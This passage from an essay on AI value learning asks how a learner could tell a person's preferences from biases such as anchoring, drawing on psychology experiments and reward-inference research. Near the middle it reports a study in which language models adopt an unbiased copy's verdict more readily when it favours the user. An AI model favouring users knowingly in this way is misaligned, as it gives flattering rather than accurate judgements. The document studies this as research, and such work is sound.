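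Even a learner that knew the content of Ana's inner state would not know her attitude to it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the same content could be a goal, a belief, a probability or a supposition. If the learner finds "I pay 40 for this bottle" in Ana's head, Ana may want to pay 40, expect to, or only be considering what would happen if she did.

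Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a version of this problem even though they can inspect every part of a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different algorithms could match the same network's internal states, and that different parts of a network could reproduce the same behaviour. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if there is no limit on the mapping's complexity. Such mappings scored over 80 percent on a standard measure of success even for networks with random settings. With sufficiently complex mappings, the same brain might therefore match both an anchored bidder and someone who loves matching numbers. To rule this out, researchers have to restrict the mappings they allow, and they can't derive the restriction from the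 network itself.

### Would a perfect model of the brain be enough?

In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that he was about to publish a post on this issue.

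Byrnes's guess follows from the problem of labels. A perfect model would show every step between the number on the machine and Ana's bid, but someone would still have to decide which steps counted as valuing the wine. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, but Lewis's puzzle about Karl assumes knowledge as complete as a perfect model would provide.

A perfect model would still be useful, because with some labels in place it could distinguish between people who behave identically. Armstrong describes two possibilities for how many labels the learner would need. In the optimistic one, designers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the learner generalises correctly. It can then make sense of psychology books and novels, which it would otherwise treat as just more human behaviour. In the pessimistic one, values and biases share too much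 mental machinery for a few examples to separate them. For instance, moral ideas about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Armstrong also thinks anchoring is closer in form to a taste than to a bias like hindsight, so examples of one bias may not help the learner recognise another.

Armstrong argues that the ability that lets people interpret one another easily may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain. If so, nobody could identify it in order to copy it without already having it.

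A critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice* also objected that people carry models of other people. If Ana imagines how pleased her extravagant brother would be with the bottle at 40, her brain contains his favourable judgement of that price, not her own. The learner needs some rule for deciding which models and judgements are hers. The critic expected most neuroscientists to doubt that they could identify such things within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other. Armstrong was fairly sure that neuroscience could establish that people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias, though he conceded that this was closer to science fiction for now.

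### Is a self-model better than a remark?

Ana's self-model has one clear advantage over anything she says: she uses it to plan, not to impress anyone, so it can't be a polite answer to a grandmother or a bluff at a poker table. But it can still be wrong. If she thinks she is thriftier than she is, she may expect to bid 25 and later sincerely say that she should have, because the same flattering self-model produces both the expectation and the statement. Inspecting her self-model would therefore get around her lies but not her honest errors, which have to be measured by experiments on introspection.

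The learner has a reason to stop at Ana's self-model instead of at her remarks, because her remarks are partly based on it. This is a weaker reason for not going a level higher. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* allows for models of models, and Ana may privately think that her expectation of 30 is stingy. The learner would then need a reason to favor the expectation over her opinion of it.

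In theory, the self-model doesn't need another remark from Ana to support it. But researchers might learn to recognise approval in a brain scan by asking people in the scanner what they approved of, and their labels would then be only as reliable as those answers.

Because the self-model is a fact about what happens in Ana's head, it could exclude readings that fit all her behaviour. It is good evidence against the textbook reading, which predicts a different inner expectation. It can exclude the sign-flipped reading only if the learner already knows which inner states are favourable, and the learner can't work that out from the self-model alone.

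It handles anchoring correctly for a bidder who is unaware of the effect, the case coherence couldn't resolve. If her self-model accounts for bottle size, it also correctly treats paying more for a magnum as reasonable. It fails for a bidder who knows her weakness and plans for it, unless the learner can tell that she expects the number to sway her and wishes it wouldn't.

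## How accurate are people about their own mistakes, and what can a test show?

A flattering self-model can produce sincere remarks that are wrong, so the learner needs to know how often people are right about themselves. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on this, but an experiment can check only part of what Ana says. "The high number pushed me up. I should have bid 25" contains two kinds of claim:

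- The number raised her bid. This is the factual part, about what caused what.
- It should not have raised her bid. This is the evaluative part, about what ought to have mattered to her.

An experimenter who controls the machine can check the factual part of Ana's claim by switching the machine off, showing her other numbers and comparing her bids. If she bids 40 in every case, the number didn't raise her bid, even if she sincerely says it did. No setting of the machine can show whether the number should have mattered, because someone who hates being swayed by it and someone who enjoys it could make the same bids.

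Even the factual part is hard to check for a single bid, because nobody can observe what Ana would have bid if she hadn't seen the number. In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, students' social security numbers clearly affected what they would pay for wine, but any one student who offered $28 might have offered it anyway. Experimenters therefore compare averages or collect many choices from each person. From their results, the learner can estimate how often remarks of a certain kind are right, but it can't determine whether this particular remark is.

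### Bias in oneself and in others

People find bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Even children show it, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that compares how prone people think they are to various biases with how prone they think others are. People's scores stayed much the same when they took it again, and didn't simply reflect intelligence, decision-making ability or self-esteem. The paper also reports that the scores predict who ignores other people's advice.

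If Ana says that random numbers sway other bidders but not her, the learner should be wary, because people commonly make such claims. Rea (2015), in *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot*, treats the pattern as close to universal, and it can't be true that nearly everyone is less biased than their peers. But the questionnaire behind this finding compares people's opinions of their own bias with their opinions of other people's, and checks neither against behaviour, so the learner can't use it to work out how often a denial like Ana's is false.

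Carey Morewedge and two colleagues asked people about judgements they had just made. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes their nine experiments, which had more than 6,000 participants. In the first, people rated how likely they were to rent invented Airbnb listings whose hosts had names that sounded either African American or white. The researchers then explained how a host's race might bias such ratings, showed each participant a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was, on a scale from 1 to 7, that bias had influenced those ratings.

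Some participants saw their own ratings labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings labelled as an algorithm's or another person's, and a further group saw ratings from a real algorithm based on their preferences. People saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm or another person, even when the ratings were their own. The label didn't change how biased the ratings were, so some of these judgements must have been wrong. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They corrected an algorithm's more often than their own, and the corrections reduced the bias, which suggests that they judged more accurately when they didn't think they were judging themselves.

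Morewedge's explanation is that we judge other people by their results but ourselves by looking back over our thoughts. Someone who remembers no thought about race concludes that race didn't affect their judgment. Ana could conclude in the same way that the random number didn't affect her bids. A learner might get a better answer by showing Ana her own bids, presented as a stranger's, and asking whether the number had affected them.

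Another of the experiments suggests that people's views about whether something should influence them can distort their judgment of whether it did. Participants more easily accepted that a host's star rating had influenced them than that the host's race had. Most people think star ratings should matter and race should not. If people more readily admit influences they approve of, they are most likely to miss the ones they would call biases.

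### What people know about how they choose

People do much better when they describe influences they were thinking about at the time. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated those weights from the choices.

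The reported and estimated weights agreed closely. Their average correlation, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated, was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, in which participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

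Morris and colleagues tested whether participants could have worked out their weights just by noticing what they chose, as a stranger could. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The original participants still did better, though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights for homes as the observers' reports did, and five times as much for films. This is good evidence that people have some private access to how they choose. The participants' accuracy also surprised specialists. A group of 147 decision researchers predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and only three of them predicted 0.80.

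People were less accurate about how they had turned those weights into a choice. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported which mental shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted who would be accurate. They used questionnaires to ask people how much insight they thought they had into themselves. The answers, which are second-level statements, were a poor guide to whether someone's first-level reports were right.

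These results don't show that Ana would be right about the number on the machine. The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and every feature was on the screen and obviously relevant. A random number is neither a feature of the wine nor something a bidder expects to use. These results are therefore compatible with the experiments that Thagard and Nisbett cite, in which people named influences that had no effect and denied real ones.

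Farber (2026) reports much less self-knowledge in a thesis on food. The 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods that varied in nine ways, and also ranked what mattered to them. Only 12.9 percent gave top rankings that matched those implied by their choices. But 27 choices give a rougher estimate than 100 do of how much each of the nine attributes matters to a person, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates.

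The estimates depend on assumptions about the planner. Morris and colleagues considered one fully rational method of choosing and several combinations of shortcuts, and used whichever fitted best. This measures how strongly a home's size affects someone's choices. Treating this as how much the person values size requires a normative assumption, though a reasonable one. If the screen had also shown a random number that affected people's choices, the same method would have given that number a weight too.

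Experiments on "choice blindness" show another limit of self-reports. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. Most people missed the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Those reasons may well have been sincere, but they can't have been accurate reports of how people chose. If a learner's records wrongly showed that Ana had bid 50, she might explain that bid too.

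People may also sense that a choice is unreliable without knowing which way they went wrong. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber ask people how certain they are that a decision is the best one for them. People who are less certain tend to respond less to the odds in a gamble and give answers nearer the middle of the range. A learner could use Ana's doubts to decide when to rely less on her bids. But if Ana says only "I'm not sure about the 40," an assistant can't tell whether to bid more or less.

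### A copy that never saw the number

When Ana says what she would have bid without the number, she is guessing what another version of herself would have done. A language model, unlike a person, can consult such a version of itself. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, which newer systems have since surpassed.

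One test used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve someone's loan. It varied the person's race and gender across 520 prompts and left both out of another 65. It measured how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no" by the log odds of the two answers. Adding race and gender changed the log odds by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1.

| How the model answered | Qwen: average distance from the uninformed answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from the uninformed answer |
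|---|---|---|
| with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from what the models would have said without the information. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured male applicants. When asked to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' gender, it favoured female ones.

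The researchers then gave each model the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the version without race and gender. The models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Their decisions were closer to those made without that information than under any other method, and showed no significant bias for or against any group. But when the models could choose whether to consult a copy, they did so at most 35 percent of the time.

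As Christian and Mazor note, people are also bad at imagining what they would have thought without some piece of information, even when they are paid to do it well. So Ana may be right that the number raised her bid but wrong that she would otherwise have bid 25. She could easily overshoot in trying to correct for it.

Even a perfect copy of a person would show only how a piece of information changed their decision, not whether the change was a bias. Christian and Mazor chose cases in which they considered the uninformed decision the fair one, and they accept that knowing a fact can sometimes make a decision fairer. If a copy of Ana that had never seen the number bid 30, the learner would know that the number had added 10 to Ana's bid. But a copy that didn't know the size of the bottle would also bid differently, and nobody would call Ana's use of the bottle's size a bias.

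A second experiment shows that an agent can have the factual answer and still not act on it. The models judged disputes between the user and someone else, and had access to the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. They adopted that verdict somewhat more often when it favoured the user. Christian and Mazor call this knowing favouritism. Similarly, Ana might learn exactly how much the number had added to her bid and keep the bid anyway, perhaps from stubbornness or because she saw nothing wrong with it.

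### An error in a preference

To study the evaluative part, researchers ask people which of their choices they would stand by. Many of these experiments grew out of a 1950s dispute between the economist Maurice Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage. In one version of Allais's puzzle, you draw one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
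|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

You choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many people choose A, which guarantees a million, and then D. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, you should ignore tickets that pay the same whichever gamble you choose, so if you prefer A to B, you should prefer C to D.

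Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Savage violated his own principle when he first saw Allais's puzzle, then convinced himself that he had made an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote his comment on changing his mind: "I have corrected an error." He granted that in an important sense preferences can't be in error, because they are subjective, but thought that they could be in a subtler sense. The disagreement is over whether he ought to have followed the principle, not over which gambles he chose.

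Slovic and Tversky's arguments changed some people's minds about this puzzle, but the most common pattern afterwards was still to break the principle. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the experiment had only 29 participants, who made hypothetical choices. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) tested 147 people with real incentives, and again many kept choices that broke the principle after hearing the case for it.

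### Rules that people accept and then break

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted to follow. Under one rule, if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when only one of the other two is available. For each of six such rules, the 110 participants, mostly students, could let the rule determine a choice or make it themselves. They accepted the rules about 85 percent of the time.

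The participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't accepted it. The difference was small enough to be chance, so wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help people follow it.

When someone broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the conflict. The person could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. To check whether people were accepting rules just to be obliging, the researchers also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A." Participants accepted only about 10 percent of these.

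| Response to a conflict | Standard rules | Opposite rules |
|---|---|---|
| changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| did something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that nearly half of these violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. This is stronger evidence than an offhand "I was wrong", because the participants could see both the rule and their choices, and either could affect their pay.

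But people who change an answer don't always improve it. In a follow-up experiment online, 500 people considered a single standard rule and its opposite. When their choices conflicted with either rule, they changed them to fit it 31 percent of the time. Some of this was probably inattention, since people who understood the task less well were more likely to accept the opposite rule. Even so, a learner that treated every revision as a correction would have counted both kinds of change as improvements.

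It is also unclear whether people who reason better revise their choices more. Participants with below-average scores on a reasoning test changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent and dropped the rule in 30 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. If so, those people are taking their answer from the rule and may not have had one of their own to correct.

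Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found good evidence for only two of the six rules that people regard violations as mistakes. They suggest that the other rules may be so complicated that people can't recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, leaving a choice unchanged doesn't prove that a person approves of it.

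### Choices that people defend

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd opposites had made the standard rules look more attractive than they were. In their own experiment, 237 participants saw four standard rules and no opposites. The researchers called the rules "choice assistants", and let people review all their relevant choices, including those that broke no rule. They also picked gambles that people might have a reason to choose against the rules. In this example, the prizes are in euros:

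| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Gambles X and Y each pay 30 20 percent of the time. X pays nothing 38 percent of the time and Y pays nothing 42 percent of the time, so X has the better odds. But someone who chooses X has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and finding out that Y would have paid 30. A person who dreads that regret may have a good reason to choose Y. In an earlier experiment with a similar pair, 42 percent of 90 people chose Y.

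Participants accepted these rules only 61 percent of the time on average. About a quarter of the cases were violations that the researchers could classify clearly. In roughly 70 percent of those, people ended up rejecting the rule and kept breaking it. In the rest, they accepted the rule and changed their choices. Of the participants whose overall behaviour fitted a clear category, 52 percent had deliberately broken at least one rule.

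Many people therefore approve of some choices that standard theory treats as irrational. We can't directly compare these percentages with those of Nielsen and Rehbeck, who let people revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it. But both experiments show that people regard some of their own violations as errors and others as reasonable. The proportions seem to depend partly on the gambles, rules and wording that researchers choose. A learner that used such an experiment to find out what Ana considers a mistake would have to make these choices too.

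Ana might accept the rule that a random number should never change her bid. When the learner shows her the bids of 40 and 25, she could satisfy the rule by bidding the same amount both times, whether 25, 40 or another figure. Her revision would show which bid she is willing to stand by after seeing the conflict. That is useful, but her revision is still part of her policy, and the sign-flipped reading predicts it too. Consistency doesn't make the figure right either, since people can rank wines sensibly while giving them arbitrary prices.

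### Turning accuracy into a weight

A learner can use experiments to measure how often the factual part of a particular kind of statement is right, and then weight new statements of that kind accordingly.

Imagine an experiment in which 100 people bid many times, with and without seeing a high number, so that researchers can tell whose bids the number raises. It raises the bids of 60 people and has no effect on the other 40. Of the 60, 36 say that the number swayed them, compared with only 4 of the 40.

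- 40 people say that the number swayed them, and 36 of them are right, which is 90 percent.
- 60 people say that it didn't, and 36 of them are right, which is 60 percent.

Here the learner should trust admissions more than denials. We would expect this pattern if people often overlook their own biases but rarely report biases they don't have. It would disappear if everyone had learned about anchoring and gave the textbook answer. Suppose that 45 of the 60 people the number swayed, and 30 of the 40 it didn't, now say that it swayed them. Their admissions are right in 45 cases out of 75, or 60 percent. The learner already had that 60 percent figure for people in general, so an admission gives it no new information.

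These weights apply only to the topic researchers measured them on. Someone who knows why she chose a flat may not know how a random number affected her bid. Since people differ so much in accuracy, the learner should also use Ana's own record where it can. If it consults her friends too, it must allow for errors they share with her.

The learner still needs to get from "the number raised her bid" to "the bid was a mistake". If we suppose for simplicity that the number is the only thing that could have made 40 a mistake, then

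P(40 was a mistake) = P(the number raised her bid) × P(it should not have, given that it did).

The invented experiment gives 0.9 for the first probability after Ana's admission but no value for the other, so the learner has to assume that value.

| Assumption | Probability that the influence was improper | Probability that 40 was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers have no bearing on what wine is worth. | 1 | 90% |
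| Ana is as reliable about what should matter as about what did. | 0.9 | 81% |
| Ana benefits from matching the number. | 0 | 0% |

The assumption in the middle row extends the evidence from one ability to another. The learner has measured how well Ana knows what moves her bids, but not how well she judges what should move them. A careful and honest person is probably careful and honest about both, but Ana could still know exactly what moves her bids and have strange standards for what should, or the reverse. Researchers would ordinarily test both abilities to see whether people who are good at one are also good at the other. Here they have no independent record of which influences should have mattered to Ana, so they can't score her answers unless they first adopt a standard, such as one of the economists' criteria for a mistake.

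### Calibration as a stopping point

Calibration gives the learner a good reason to stop the regress at Ana's factual remarks. Researchers can compare those remarks with what actually changes her bids in experiments where someone else controls the number, so the learner doesn't have to rely on Ana's own view of how reliable she is. The results of Morris and colleagues suggest that her view would add little anyway.

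Calibration doesn't exclude the sign-flipped reading. On both the anchored and the sign-flipped reading, the high number moved Ana from 25 to 40, and every factual test would come out the same way. Calibration can rule out the textbook reading, in which the low number pulled her bid down. If she also bids 25 when the machine is off, that reading is wrong about the cause. But a similar reading would still be possible, in which she habitually bids too little for wine and the high number happened to correct her.

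In the anchoring case, calibration can show that the number raised Ana's bid, as she said it did. It can also show that she was right to say she bid more after learning that the bottle was twice as large. To classify the number's effect as a bias and the size's effect as a good reason to pay more, the learner has to assume that size matters to the value of wine and random numbers don't.

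## What do current learning systems assume when a person says "that was a mistake"?

A working system needs a source for the assumption that the value of wine depends on bottle size but not on random numbers. Designers can write assumptions about people into a formula, or they can train the system on human text and hope it picks up the assumptions people make about one another.

### A remark as a choice

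People can show a robot what they want by demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts, giving an instruction or reaching for the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed interpreting all of these in the same way. The person picks an option c from a set C, and each option stands for something the robot could do, written ψ(c). Switching the robot off stands for the robot staying where it is, and leaving it on stands for the robot carrying on. Better options are more probable:

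P(c | R, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C.

This model extends noisy rationality from actions to words. When the options are sentences, it is equivalent to the rational speech act model. If the rationality parameter β is very large, the person always picks the best option, and if it is 0, they pick at random. Negative values, covered in an appendix, describe people who tend to pick badly.

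Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining someone who settles for options that are good enough. If we know only how far this person falls short of the best option on average, the formula adds the fewest further assumptions about their choices. But β is positive only if the person does better than chance, which the justification doesn't guarantee. The formula is also an idealisation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that someone who chose with exactly these probabilities would have to know exactly how good every option was.

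To apply the formula to Ana, suppose she can say either "I should have bid 25" or "The 40 was right", which stand for bidding 25 and bidding 40. The better bid scores 1 more than the other, and the learner starts with even odds on which is better. Each choice in favour of 25 multiplies the odds that 25 is better by exp(β), and each choice in favour of 40 divides them by exp(β). After the high number, Ana bid 40 and then said she should have bid 25. Jeon and colleagues allow each kind of feedback its own β, so the odds that 25 is better become exp(β for remarks − β for bids).

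| β for bids | β for remarks | Probability that 25 was the better bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% |
| −1 | −2 | 27% |

The top three rows use the same bid and remark, so the learner's conclusion depends on whether the designer expected people to be more rational when they bid or when they comment on their bids. The bottom row flips the signs of both β and the reward in the top row. These changes cancel, because (−β) · (−R) = β · R, so both rows explain what Ana did and said equally well. Designers exclude the bottom row by assuming β is positive. The regress stops at this assumption in their systems, and most people would accept it without argument.

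Jeon and colleagues also noticed that people reveal information by which kind of feedback they choose. Suppose a robot is heading for lava, and its owner can either switch it off or push it onto a different path, but every path crosses the lava. If the owner switches it off, a robot that considers the pushes the owner rejected can be more confident that lava is bad than one that ignores them. The formula also covers this choice, using another parameter, β₀, for how well people choose between kinds of feedback.

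The robot now needs a value for β₀. In simulations, the exact value made little difference to the robot's beliefs when people chose their feedback fairly carefully. When people chose it at random, a robot that assumed they had chosen carefully made large errors. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption for people who turn out to be bad at choosing feedback. That is sensible, but a designer can't identify those people without knowing which feedback would have served each person best, and that depends on what the person wants.

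### Speakers who are trying to help

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, built a learner that assumes the speaker wants to be helpful. In their experiment, 99 people played guides to tourists picking mushrooms. Each guide advised 28 tourists, choosing from menus either an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions to those who would go on to patches the guide couldn't see.

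The learner inferred from each sentence the values the guide had in mind. It had no information about how far ahead the guide was planning, so it inferred that as well. The table shows how well different learners would then have done at new patches.

| What the learner assumed about the guide | Average reward per choice |
|---|---|
| means only what the words literally say | 0.79 |
| plans a fixed distance ahead (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
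| plans for the number of patches on the tourist's itinerary | 0.93 |
| plans an unknown distance ahead | 0.94 |

The uncertain learner even did slightly better than the one that knew the itinerary, because the guides didn't follow the theory exactly. This is good evidence that modeling the speaker helps and that a designer shouldn't be too sure of the model's details.

But Sumers and colleagues had set the mushrooms' values themselves, so they could test rationality parameters from 1 to 10 and use the one that gave the best results, which was 3. Nobody has an independent record of what wine is worth to Ana, so nobody can tune a parameter for her remarks this way. The guides also knew the values they were describing. They often chose a true description even when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourists more. That is encouraging evidence of people's honesty, but it doesn't show how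 often they judge their own mistakes correctly.

In Ana's case, "bid 25 for this bottle" is an instruction, and "random numbers don't change what wine is worth" is a description. The description is more useful to an assistant that will bid for her at many auctions, but more damaging if she is wrong.

### Giving words a special job

Later systems often treat words differently from actions. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot uses spoken corrections to revise its list of features that matter, and demonstrations to learn how much each one matters. If Ana says that the number shouldn't have affected her bids, a learner like this can take the number off its list. It can then no longer explain the gap between her bids as a taste for matching numbers, so it has to treat the gap as noise. But it still has to estimate the wine's value from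 bids that the number affected, and it relies on Ana being right about which features belong on the list.

In other systems, people's words define the reward instead of providing evidence about it, so the designer has adopted something like the breakfast rule. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods of this kind, in which a language model turns a description of a task into code for a reward function. In one of them, Eureka, the model then refines the code using summaries of how training went.

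*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) does without a separate reward function. A language model learns which answers tend to attract which comments, and the developer then asks it for the kind of answer that attracts praise:

P(answer | praise) ∝ P(answer) × P(praise | answer).

Suppose an assistant is equally inclined to bid 40 or 25, and Ana would praise it 20 percent of the time for bidding 40 and 60 percent of the time for bidding 25. If the developer asks for a bid she would praise, it bids 25 three times out of four. The paper proves that this is the best policy when the reward is the logarithm of the probability of praise, minus a penalty for departing from the assistant's original behaviour. The method takes Ana's approval as the goal, so it needs no parameter for her reliability, and the assistant learns to make the wrong bid if that is the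 one she would praise.

The praise may also come from another model rather than Ana. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge scores and comments on a simulator's imitation of a person, and the simulator tries again using the comments. Training then makes the simulator's first attempts more like its improved ones and makes it better at using comments. The simulator learns the judge's standards, just as a system trained on a labelled database of lies learns the labellers' standards.

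### Do language models share our assumptions about one another?

A chatbot has no explicit setting for how reliable Ana is, so if she types "that was a mistake, I should have bid 25", its reply depends on what it learned in training. It was trained mostly to predict human text, in which people often call one another's choices foolish or sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann proposed looking for the missing normative assumptions in this kind of talk. A model that predicts such talk well might have learned those assumptions without anyone writing them down.

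Developers usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that this method assumes people's choices approximately maximise some reward. Developers usually model the comparisons with the formula Jeon and colleagues use, applied to two options. They therefore still assume that people mostly choose well, but here those people are the raters. If the raters preferred answers that took users' self-criticism at face value, the chatbot will probably take Ana's at face value too.

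*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models interpret people's choices as other people do. It borrowed an experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets for it, for example, suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97.

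In a second version, the items were electric shocks. Both people's rankings and GPT-4o's then fitted the theories of rational choice less well, but GPT-4o's ranking still correlated at 0.87 with people's, compared with 0.74 with the theory it matched best. This suggests that GPT-4o had picked up some of people's own habits of interpretation, not just a textbook theory of rational choice. But none of the 47 choices involved an evident mistake or a remark about one, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle Ana's self-criticism.

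Liu and colleagues also asked the models to predict what people would choose in 9,831 decisions between gambles. They compared the predictions with a simple standard of rationality, choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff.

| | Correlation with choosing the highest average payoff | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| people's actual choices | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o's predictions of them | 0.94 | 0.61 |

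GPT-4o predicted that people would choose far more rationally than they did. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen. This standard of rationality is strict, since a cautious person may have good reason to accept a lower average payoff for more certainty. But GPT-4o's task was to predict what people chose, so the strict standard doesn't excuse its errors.

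Psychologists had earlier found that people make a similar error about one another, interpreting other people's choices as almost perfectly rational although they don't choose that way themselves. The language models' predictions therefore seem to match what people expect of others, even where those expectations are mistaken. A learner that relied on such a model might look too hard for a good reason behind Ana's 40. It might also accept her remark too easily, because many texts describe anchoring. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' error may come from training on books and articles that editors have cleared of mistakes.

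Their experiments used models from early 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, while in tasks about beliefs, the most advanced ones often answered rationally. These were the models' own answers, so the study doesn't show whether newer models are better at predicting people's errors.

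Developers can improve such predictions by training on what people do. Binz and Schulz, for example, fine-tuned a language model on a large collection of choices between gambles. Centaur, a 2025 model of human choice, also predicts behaviour without dividing it into a planner and a reward function. Even a perfect model of this kind would contain only Ana's policy, so every way of dividing that policy into a planner and a reward function would remain possible.

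An ordinary language model can more usefully predict what other people would say about Ana's bids. If nearly everyone would call the 40 a mistake, the developer gets the same verdict whether the model shares people's assumptions or merely predicts how they talk. The difference matters when people disagree or the case is unlike anything in the training text. The prediction then has to be about a particular person, such as an economist, a wine dealer or a friend who wants to cheer her up. It may also depend on who is asking, since Christian and Mazor found that models adopted a verdict more readily when it favoured the user. Training on text can supply the assumptions people broadly share, but developers still have to decide whose verdicts count, and in what circumstances.

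### What a wrong assumption costs

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The kind of error determines how bad the result is.

Misjudging how random someone's choices are may do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, within limits, this error only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, so the best option stays the best. That holds when the learner has one kind of evidence. When Ana's bids and remarks conflict, the learner's conclusion depends on how reliable it assumes each is relative to the other, and an error in that assumption can reverse the conclusion.

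In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the learner's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person was short-sighted and chose a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far ahead to affect the decision. A learner that assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the distant reward couldn't be much better. It would make a similar mistake about Ana if it mistook the effect of the number for a preference.

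Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a learner with a nearly correct model of people can still infer the wrong reward. When actions can vary continuously, there is always a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model as little as we like but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. Their proof constructs this person by altering the behaviour at exactly the actions in the learner's data, and they consider it unlikely that real errors in a model would line up with the data this way.

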